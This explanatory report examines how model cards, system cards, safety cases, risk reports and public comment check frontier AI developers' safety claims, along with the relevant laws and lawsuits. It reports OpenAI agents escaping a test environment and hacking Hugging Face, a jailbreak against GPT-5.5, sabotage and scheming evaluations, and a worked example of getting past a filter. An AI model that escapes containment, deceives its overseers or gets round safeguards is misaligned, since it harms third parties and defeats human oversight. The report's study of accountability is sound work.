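# Published safety cases, model cards and public comment as checks on AI developers' safety claims

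## What are safety cases, model cards and public comment, and how could they check a safety claim?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents about the safety of their models. Some list test results and known limits. In others, the developer argues that a model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. The developer writes the document, chooses the evidence and usually makes the decision that the document defends. Publication lets people who had no part in that decision examine the claims, including academics, engineers at other firms, government testers, journalists and other readers. Whether they can expose a wrong safety claim depends on which document they get, when they get it, and what the developer must do if someone objects.

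### The documents, and public comment

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, setting out its intended uses, test results and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. By then, researchers had found that some commercial face-recognition systems failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and these faults had come to light only after the products were in use. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine headings. One sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists adding cartoon smiles to pictures as a suitable use and judging emotion as an unsuitable one. Its test results, split by age and sex, show that the program's reports of a smile are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

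Mitchell and colleagues did not expect model cards to be used for enforcement. The card lists where to send questions and comments, but no one is required to reply. They meant it to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the benefits outweigh the risks, so it helps a buyer choose a model but comes too late to stop a release. They also conceded that the card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

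A system card is the longer document that a frontier developer issues when it releases a model, covering its capability tests, its safeguards and the reasons for release. Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not cross the company's threshold for AI research and development. But the company admitted in the system card that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. David Robinson led the writing of such reports at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, until he resigned, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* by the blogger thezvi.

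A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards or a new assessment. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic plans automated filters on conversations, access controls, security measures and a continual search for ways around these safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reports that those it covers also set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness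 Framework, and a later companion document (OpenAI, 2026) relates it to new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

In a risk report, a developer periodically assesses the catastrophic risk from its models as a whole. Anthropic staff wrote a pilot in 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic published the first report under its rewritten policy. The company removed one appendix before publication and marked it as redacted in the table of contents. By August the report had grown to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend.

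A safety case is a developer's or operator's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety regulation had traditionally meant following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that this made companies examine the safety of their systems comprehensively, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). A safety case makes the operator responsible for that examination. In nuclear power and at onshore and offshore petrochemical installations, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. The aviation, defence and self-driving car industries also use safety cases. Practitioners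 mostly think they work and critics say they create false assurance, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way.

Public comment invites anyone to respond to a proposal before a decision is made. Most of what people write about AI safety documents is unsolicited and usually comes after publication, but it can still have an effect. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, readers pointed out that its definition of a threshold for automated AI research was ambiguous. Within about six weeks, Anthropic issued a clearer definition, though it said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

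The documents differ most in who stands behind them and in how late they arrive.

| Form | Who writes it | When | Which decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | With the model, after the decision to release | A user's choice of whether and how to use the model |
| System card | Staff of a frontier developer | With a model release | The developer's decision to release |
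| Safety framework | The developer; at Anthropic the board approves changes | Ahead of the models it covers, with revisions | Which safeguards a capability calls for |
| Risk report | In-house experts; at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated officer approve it | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Whether to go on developing and deploying |
| Safety case | The developer, with a separate reviewer | Before a major decision, and ideally from design to retirement | Whether one particular system may go ahead |
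| Public comment | Anyone | Before the decision if invited, at any time if not | Whatever is still open |

In practice the forms overlap. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes numbered claims about what earlier models lead one to expect, what the alignment tests found, and why the model could not have undermined those tests. This makes it close to a safety case, though it isn't called one. Buhl and colleagues think system cards already contain safety arguments, though only implicit ones.

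### The parts of a safety case, in an invented example

Suppose that a company wants to offer a chat model on its website, and that its tests show the model knows enough about computer intrusion to help a beginner attack a hospital's network. Its safety case might run like this:

1. Top claim: for the next twelve months, offering the model on the website with its safeguards switched on will not significantly raise the chance that a beginner cripples a hospital network.
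2. Filter sub-claim: an automated filter stops requests for this kind of help. Evidence: company testers made 2,000 attempts and the filter stopped 1,990.
3. Monitoring sub-claim: staff find and ban users who keep trying. Evidence: in a drill, staff caught all twenty mock attackers within a day.
4. Access sub-claim: nobody can reach the model except through the website. Evidence: a security firm's audit.
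5. Argument: a beginner needs the model's help and can seek it only on the website, where the filter stops nearly every request and staff remove those who persist. So the beginner does not get the help.

The evidence consists of things that happened, such as a test or an audit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines the argument as a rule that bridges the evidence and the top claim. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, which here is twelve months and one website, and the starting assumption that the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise.

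An outsider can challenge such a case with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The quickest challenge here is a counterexample. If someone posts a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past the filter every time, the sub-claim about the filter is false. Another critic might question the evidence instead, asking whether the testers tried the same version of the filter that customers will get.

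The conclusion does not follow even if every piece of evidence is accurate. The filter let through 10 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.5%. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, a user who makes 200 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Staff need up to a day to catch a persistent user, and a simple script can send 200 requests much faster than that. The company could reply by locking any account after 20 attempts, which cuts the chance of a success to about 10% for each account. The critic would then ask what stops an attacker from opening ten accounts.

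Another defeater appears only when the evidence for the filter and the monitoring is considered together. Both sets of evidence come from staff who played attackers, so both sub-claims fail if staff are poor stand-ins for real attackers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a full safety case built partly on an earlier one from Google DeepMind, records the same kind of defeater, in which two claims rest on the same evaluation method. Its table also lists a step that the authors withdrew for lack of evidence. Some defeaters in the table remain open, which the authors take to mean that the case needs more work, not that it fails.

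The invented company makes a control argument: the model could do harm, but safeguards prevent it. With a weaker model, the company could have made an inability argument, that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to use inability arguments, and expect these to stop working as models improve. The arguments that would have to replace them, including control, do not yet have well-established methods behind them. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

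Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, would raise a different objection, that the company began its safety case after it had finished the model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because planes happen not to crash in tests. A case that starts at the end risks becoming a rubber stamp, which their field calls "paper safety". By then, it is also too late for outside critics to ask whether the model should have learned about intrusion at all.

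### From publication to a changed decision

The institute's researchers describe a loop in which an organisation reviews its own safety cases. A writer sends the case to a red team, whose job is to find its faults. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. The public takes no part in this process. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think the method is currently most useful within companies, and they mention publication only as a future possibility. Outside readers could do the red team's work only if the developer states a claim and shows the evidence, a competent reader objects, the developer answers, and the decision can still be changed.

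Critics can use a claim only if it could turn out to be wrong. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate that readers can dispute: a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a catastrophe. By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's system card for v3.2 did not mention any safety testing before release, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out in *The problem with DeepSeek*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or withheld the results.

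When a developer gives no evidence for a safety claim, the public has to take it on trust. The question of which version of a filter the testers had tried arose in practice with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK institute found a jailbreak that defeated the model's safeguards across the board after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) said this left the public with OpenAI's word.

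Few members of the public can check a safety document properly, because finding an error in a 186-page report requires a skilled reader with weeks to spend and no stake in the answer. If no such reader examines a published document, its errors can go unnoticed for years. Anthropic looks for external reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, who have no financial interest in the company, and whose income does not depend entirely on AI developers. OpenAI has signed up four outside assessors, including METR, and promised them access to internal models and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

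Developers also have to respond to questions and objections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and on five passages missing from the public version. Ordinary readers cannot count on the company to answer their questions. If a developer doesn't respond to an objection, outsiders cannot tell whether it is fatal or based on a misunderstanding, and laws that require companies to publish do not necessarily require them to respond.

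Finally, whether an outside check can influence the decision to release a model depends heavily on timing. An Anthropic risk report covers models that are already in public use. When there is an external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, but by then the chief executive and the responsible officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to hold the review earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that requires a safety review before a model passes from research to use by employees, and another before release. Those reviews are internal, though, and an outsider who sees only the system card learns about the model after both. An objection at that stage can still lead to better safeguards for the next model, but it can affect the current release only if the developer is willing to withdraw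 or restrict a product that customers already use.

Publication might also act as a check before anyone outside sees the draft, because a developer who expects hostile readers may drop a weak argument or run a missing test. Anthropic hopes for something similar from its published safety goals, which it calls a "forcing function". This effect is hard to measure because it leaves few public traces.

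### Informativeness and contestability

A document is informative to the extent that it should change a careful reader's estimate of the risk. It is contestable to the extent that an outsider can identify, test and dispute a claim in it and get an answer. A document can have one of these qualities without the other. For example, one line from a trusted inspector who has seen everything may be highly informative but leave outsiders nothing to contest. A model card with complete test code may be open to every challenge, yet contain only what readers already knew.

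Length and polish have little to do with informativeness, as an illustrative calculation with invented figures makes clear. Suppose that 5% of models are unsafe. Suppose also that developers write "low risk" on the cards of 98% of the safe models and 90% of the unsafe ones, because their tests miss most problems or because they read doubtful results kindly. For a reader who sees "low risk" on a card, the chance that the model is unsafe is

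(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.045 / 0.976 ≈ 4.6%.

Out of 10,000 models, 9,760 have cards with the reassuring words, and 450 of those models, about 4.6%, are unsafe. The reader's initial estimate of the risk was 5%, so seeing the words barely changes it. A card without them is rare but much more informative. Only 240 models have such a card, and 50 of them are unsafe, a risk of about 21%.

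An external review that halved the share of unsafe models that pass, from 90% to 45%, and treated safe ones as before would cut the number of unsafe models with a "low risk" card from 450 to 225. The chance that a model with such a card is unsafe would fall from 4.6% to about 2.4%. The card's wording would stay the same, but it would be better evidence of safety because fewer unsafe models would receive it. Contestability can raise informativeness in this way, since requiring developers to answer objections is one way to make it harder for unsafe models to pass. Another hundred pages of test results would leave the figure at 4.6% unless they had the same effect.

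## What must developers publish, and who can punish a false claim?

Frontier developers began publishing safety documents voluntarily. By December 2026, California and the European Union required developers to publish some of them, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Under each of these laws, a public authority can fine a developer. None of them lets an ordinary reader demand the evidence for a safety claim or an answer to an objection.

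### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute as the legislature passed it. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amendment adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

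The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act states the duties of these models' developers only in general terms, and a code of practice (2025) gives the details. Developers can sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

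| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Safety framework; a report with each new model | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
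| Sent to the authorities | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Ownership details; incident reports within 72 hours | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework and model report; reports of serious incidents |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Largely as in California | For audits: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public and national security | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
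| False statements | Illegal if material, unless reasonable and in good faith | Illegal if material | Fines for misleading statements | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
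| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

California's SB 53 only requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A company can therefore leave out its test data, and its reasoning from that data to a release, without redacting anything. A system card satisfies the law if it includes the required summaries. The company's safety framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. But the company chooses the thresholds, and the law doesn't limit how much risk the company may accept.

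When a developer redacts a document, it must describe the kind of material it removed and give a reason, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Nobody outside the company has to approve the redaction. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, and SB 53 exempts both from California's public-records law. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year.

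SB 53's ban on false statements extends beyond the documents it requires developers to publish. It covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk from its models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The clause on fines mentions only large developers. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

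In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. It is also unclear how much more the state will learn than the public. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the attorney general and the emergency-management agency receive the redacted report too.

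Under the EU's arrangement, the regulator receives far more information than the public. A signatory of the code sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but it publishes only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The fines can be much larger than in the United States. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California.

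### What an outsider can ask for

SB 53 requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, but it does not require them to reply. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public. Each year, the Department of Technology must consider the views of academics, industry and other groups before it recommends changes to the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. There is no such procedure for a developer's safety claims.

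SB 53 entitles only a developer's own employees to an answer when they raise a concern. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger or a breach of the law through an anonymous internal channel. A large developer must then send them monthly updates on its investigation and response. Illinois has a similar rule, but New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

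In the EU, businesses that build products on someone else's model have the right to obtain technical documentation from the developer and to complain to the AI Office if they think the developer has broken the AI Act. This makes them better placed than academics or journalists to contest a claim, but they depend on the developer as a supplier.

An outsider who finds a false claim can't sue the developer for the fine under these state laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini compared the three laws and found that New York's and Illinois's expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's does not, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

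### Promises that go beyond the law

None of the four sets of rules requires a public risk report of the kind Anthropic issues. Anthropic promises these reports, and external review of some of them, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its board can change. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. To find out whether a particular promise is enforceable, a reader must first check which document contains it.

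The ban on false statements still applies to what a company publishes voluntarily. California could fine Anthropic for knowingly understating a catastrophic risk in a risk report, even though state law does not require Anthropic to publish one. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer publishing only what the law requires.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and no authority can fine a company merely for breaking it. Executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed it and committed their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

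### When the company decides whether a duty applies

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

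OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It said its tests and its internal experts' judgement indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

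The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or public finding on the allegation was known by December 2026.

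SB 53 favours the critics on one point, because its good-faith defence covers statements but not a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, which is a separate violation. A sincere but mistaken interpretation by OpenAI could therefore still break the law. However, a court would have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI could also have changed the rule openly, since SB 53 allows a developer to amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

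New York City has enforced a similar publication duty since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to select candidates for jobs or promotion must commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary of the results. But the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the postings as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%. Only 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases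 from disobedience, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

The comparison with AI developers is only partly apt. Few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a missing report for a well-known new model would be easy to notice. Developers have discretion later, when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, an event counts as a critical incident or a passage is a trade secret. With GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could at least see that OpenAI had made such a decision, because the system card contained its interpretation. They would have had much less to examine if the company had judged internally that the model fell below the "high" level and published only the conclusion.

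### Consumer and securities law

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and developers must publish a report on a model only once they make it available to others. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

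State officials turned to older laws. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California then opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and, on November 16, sued. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. However, the Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

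The state's case concerns the kind of assurance that safety documents contain. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The attorney general alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies, and that it missed or ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

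The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If a state official with subpoena powers has trouble getting the underlying records, an academic who writes to the contact address in a system card can expect to get less.

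Consumer law has some advantages over SB 53 for a case like this. In California, the state must show that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public, but it does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The same reasoning could apply to a system card, though a developer would probably argue that a technical report is scientific speech with stronger constitutional protection.

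The penalties also work differently from SB 53's. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It would take 400 violations to equal SB 53's maximum for one. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could make the total large because ChatGPT has so many users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it is seeking a court order to change how the company works, which could matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

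Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want a court to halt the development of new models. A private plaintiff under this law must show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is difficult when its complaint is that a company has exposed everyone to a risk.

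Investors have stronger rights. Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5 covers statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in a private company, but investors who sue under it must prove intent or recklessness. A safety claim in a system card could fall under that rule if investors relied on it.

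Many safety claims are opinions, such as a judgement that a risk is "very low". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion that a reasonable investor would need. If a developer wrote in its prospectus that it believed its safeguards were adequate, but didn't mention that its own testers had concluded the opposite, investors might have a claim even if the executives believed what they wrote.

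Securities law, however, protects investors by compensating them for losses on their shares. They can recover little if a false safety claim endangers the public without affecting the share price. The law also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since investors can hardly complain about a risk that the prospectus described. A prospectus may therefore describe what could go wrong more frankly than a system card does, without giving any more evidence of how likely it is.

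### Federal bills that would override the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the state AI laws, though the Trump administration had tried to weaken them. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

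Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have barred states for three years from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

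After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would set minimum federal rules and let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Even the original bill would have left laws of general application in place, so California could probably have continued to sue over misleading safety statements under its consumer law. But the bill might have stopped the state from requiring developers to publish the documents that contain their safety statements.

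## How much do model cards and system cards tell an outside reader?

Current laws let developers choose most of the evidence that goes into a model card or system card. Several groups of researchers have examined what developers include. A reader can usually learn which tests a developer ran and roughly how the model did, but the cards seldom give enough detail to repeat a test or to see why the results justified a release.

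### Counts of what developers disclose

In an early large study in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. Developers had adopted the format but often left parts of it empty. They were least likely to fill in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact, according to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*.

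*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index's third edition, scored 13 large companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

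The mean score on the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about the size and composition of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average, compared with 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power.

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM let outsiders reproduce a risk test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a model did well because it was trained on the answers.

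The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this does not show that companies became more secretive. Stanford University (2025) warned that the criteria had changed, and Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. They did find some clear reversals, such as AI21 Labs disclosing its training computation in 2024 but withholding it in 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

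Most of the Index has little to do with safety claims. Companies earn points for disclosing their water use, organisation chart and training costs, while only ten indicators fall under the headings of risks and safeguards. The ranking changes if one counts those ten alone:

| Company | All indicators (of 100) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
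| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scores twice as high as OpenAI overall but lower on risks and safeguards.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gives safety more weight, with safety evaluations counting for 25% of the score and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, for 20%. A program searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, only mentioned, or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gap was in deception by the model, where developers lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

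xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas but 14 out of 100 in the Index. Part of the difference may be due to the models, since the Index team scored Grok 3 and the Atlas team reviewed documentation for the later Grok 4.1. The two teams also asked different questions, and neither score measures how likely xAI's safety claims are to be true.

A newer audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 individual test results published for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers had supplied none.

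Readers can rarely compare a developer's figure with a second measurement. Researchers found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. These benchmarks cover all kinds of abilities, so the percentages may not hold for safety tests alone, but they are a reason to doubt any single figure published without its test settings.

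AI agents, which can browse the web, fill in forms and carry out other tasks for a user, often lack this documentation. A Cambridge-led team studied 30 agents and found that only four had their own system card and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Most AI Agents Skip Safety Reports*. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's tools and memory also affect what it does.

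*Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar check of 14 image and video generators. Only OpenAI's cards for its two Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no tests on either subject, and Midjourney had no card. The paper cautions that a company may have undocumented safeguards.

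### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared how seven companies reported tests for dangerous capabilities in their leading models as of July 2025. "Scheming" here means that a model secretly pursues its own aims.

| Company and model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research | Scheming | Length of document |
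|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | High detail | High detail | High detail | High detail | 122 pages |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High, from an outside tester only | 31.5 pages |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | High | High | High, but on ability rather than inclination | 17 pages |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal, no figures | Minimal, no figures | None | None | 14.5 pages |
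| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None | None | 22 pages, none on safety tests |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | None | None | None | None | 12.5 pages, one on safety tests |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | None | None | None | No card found |

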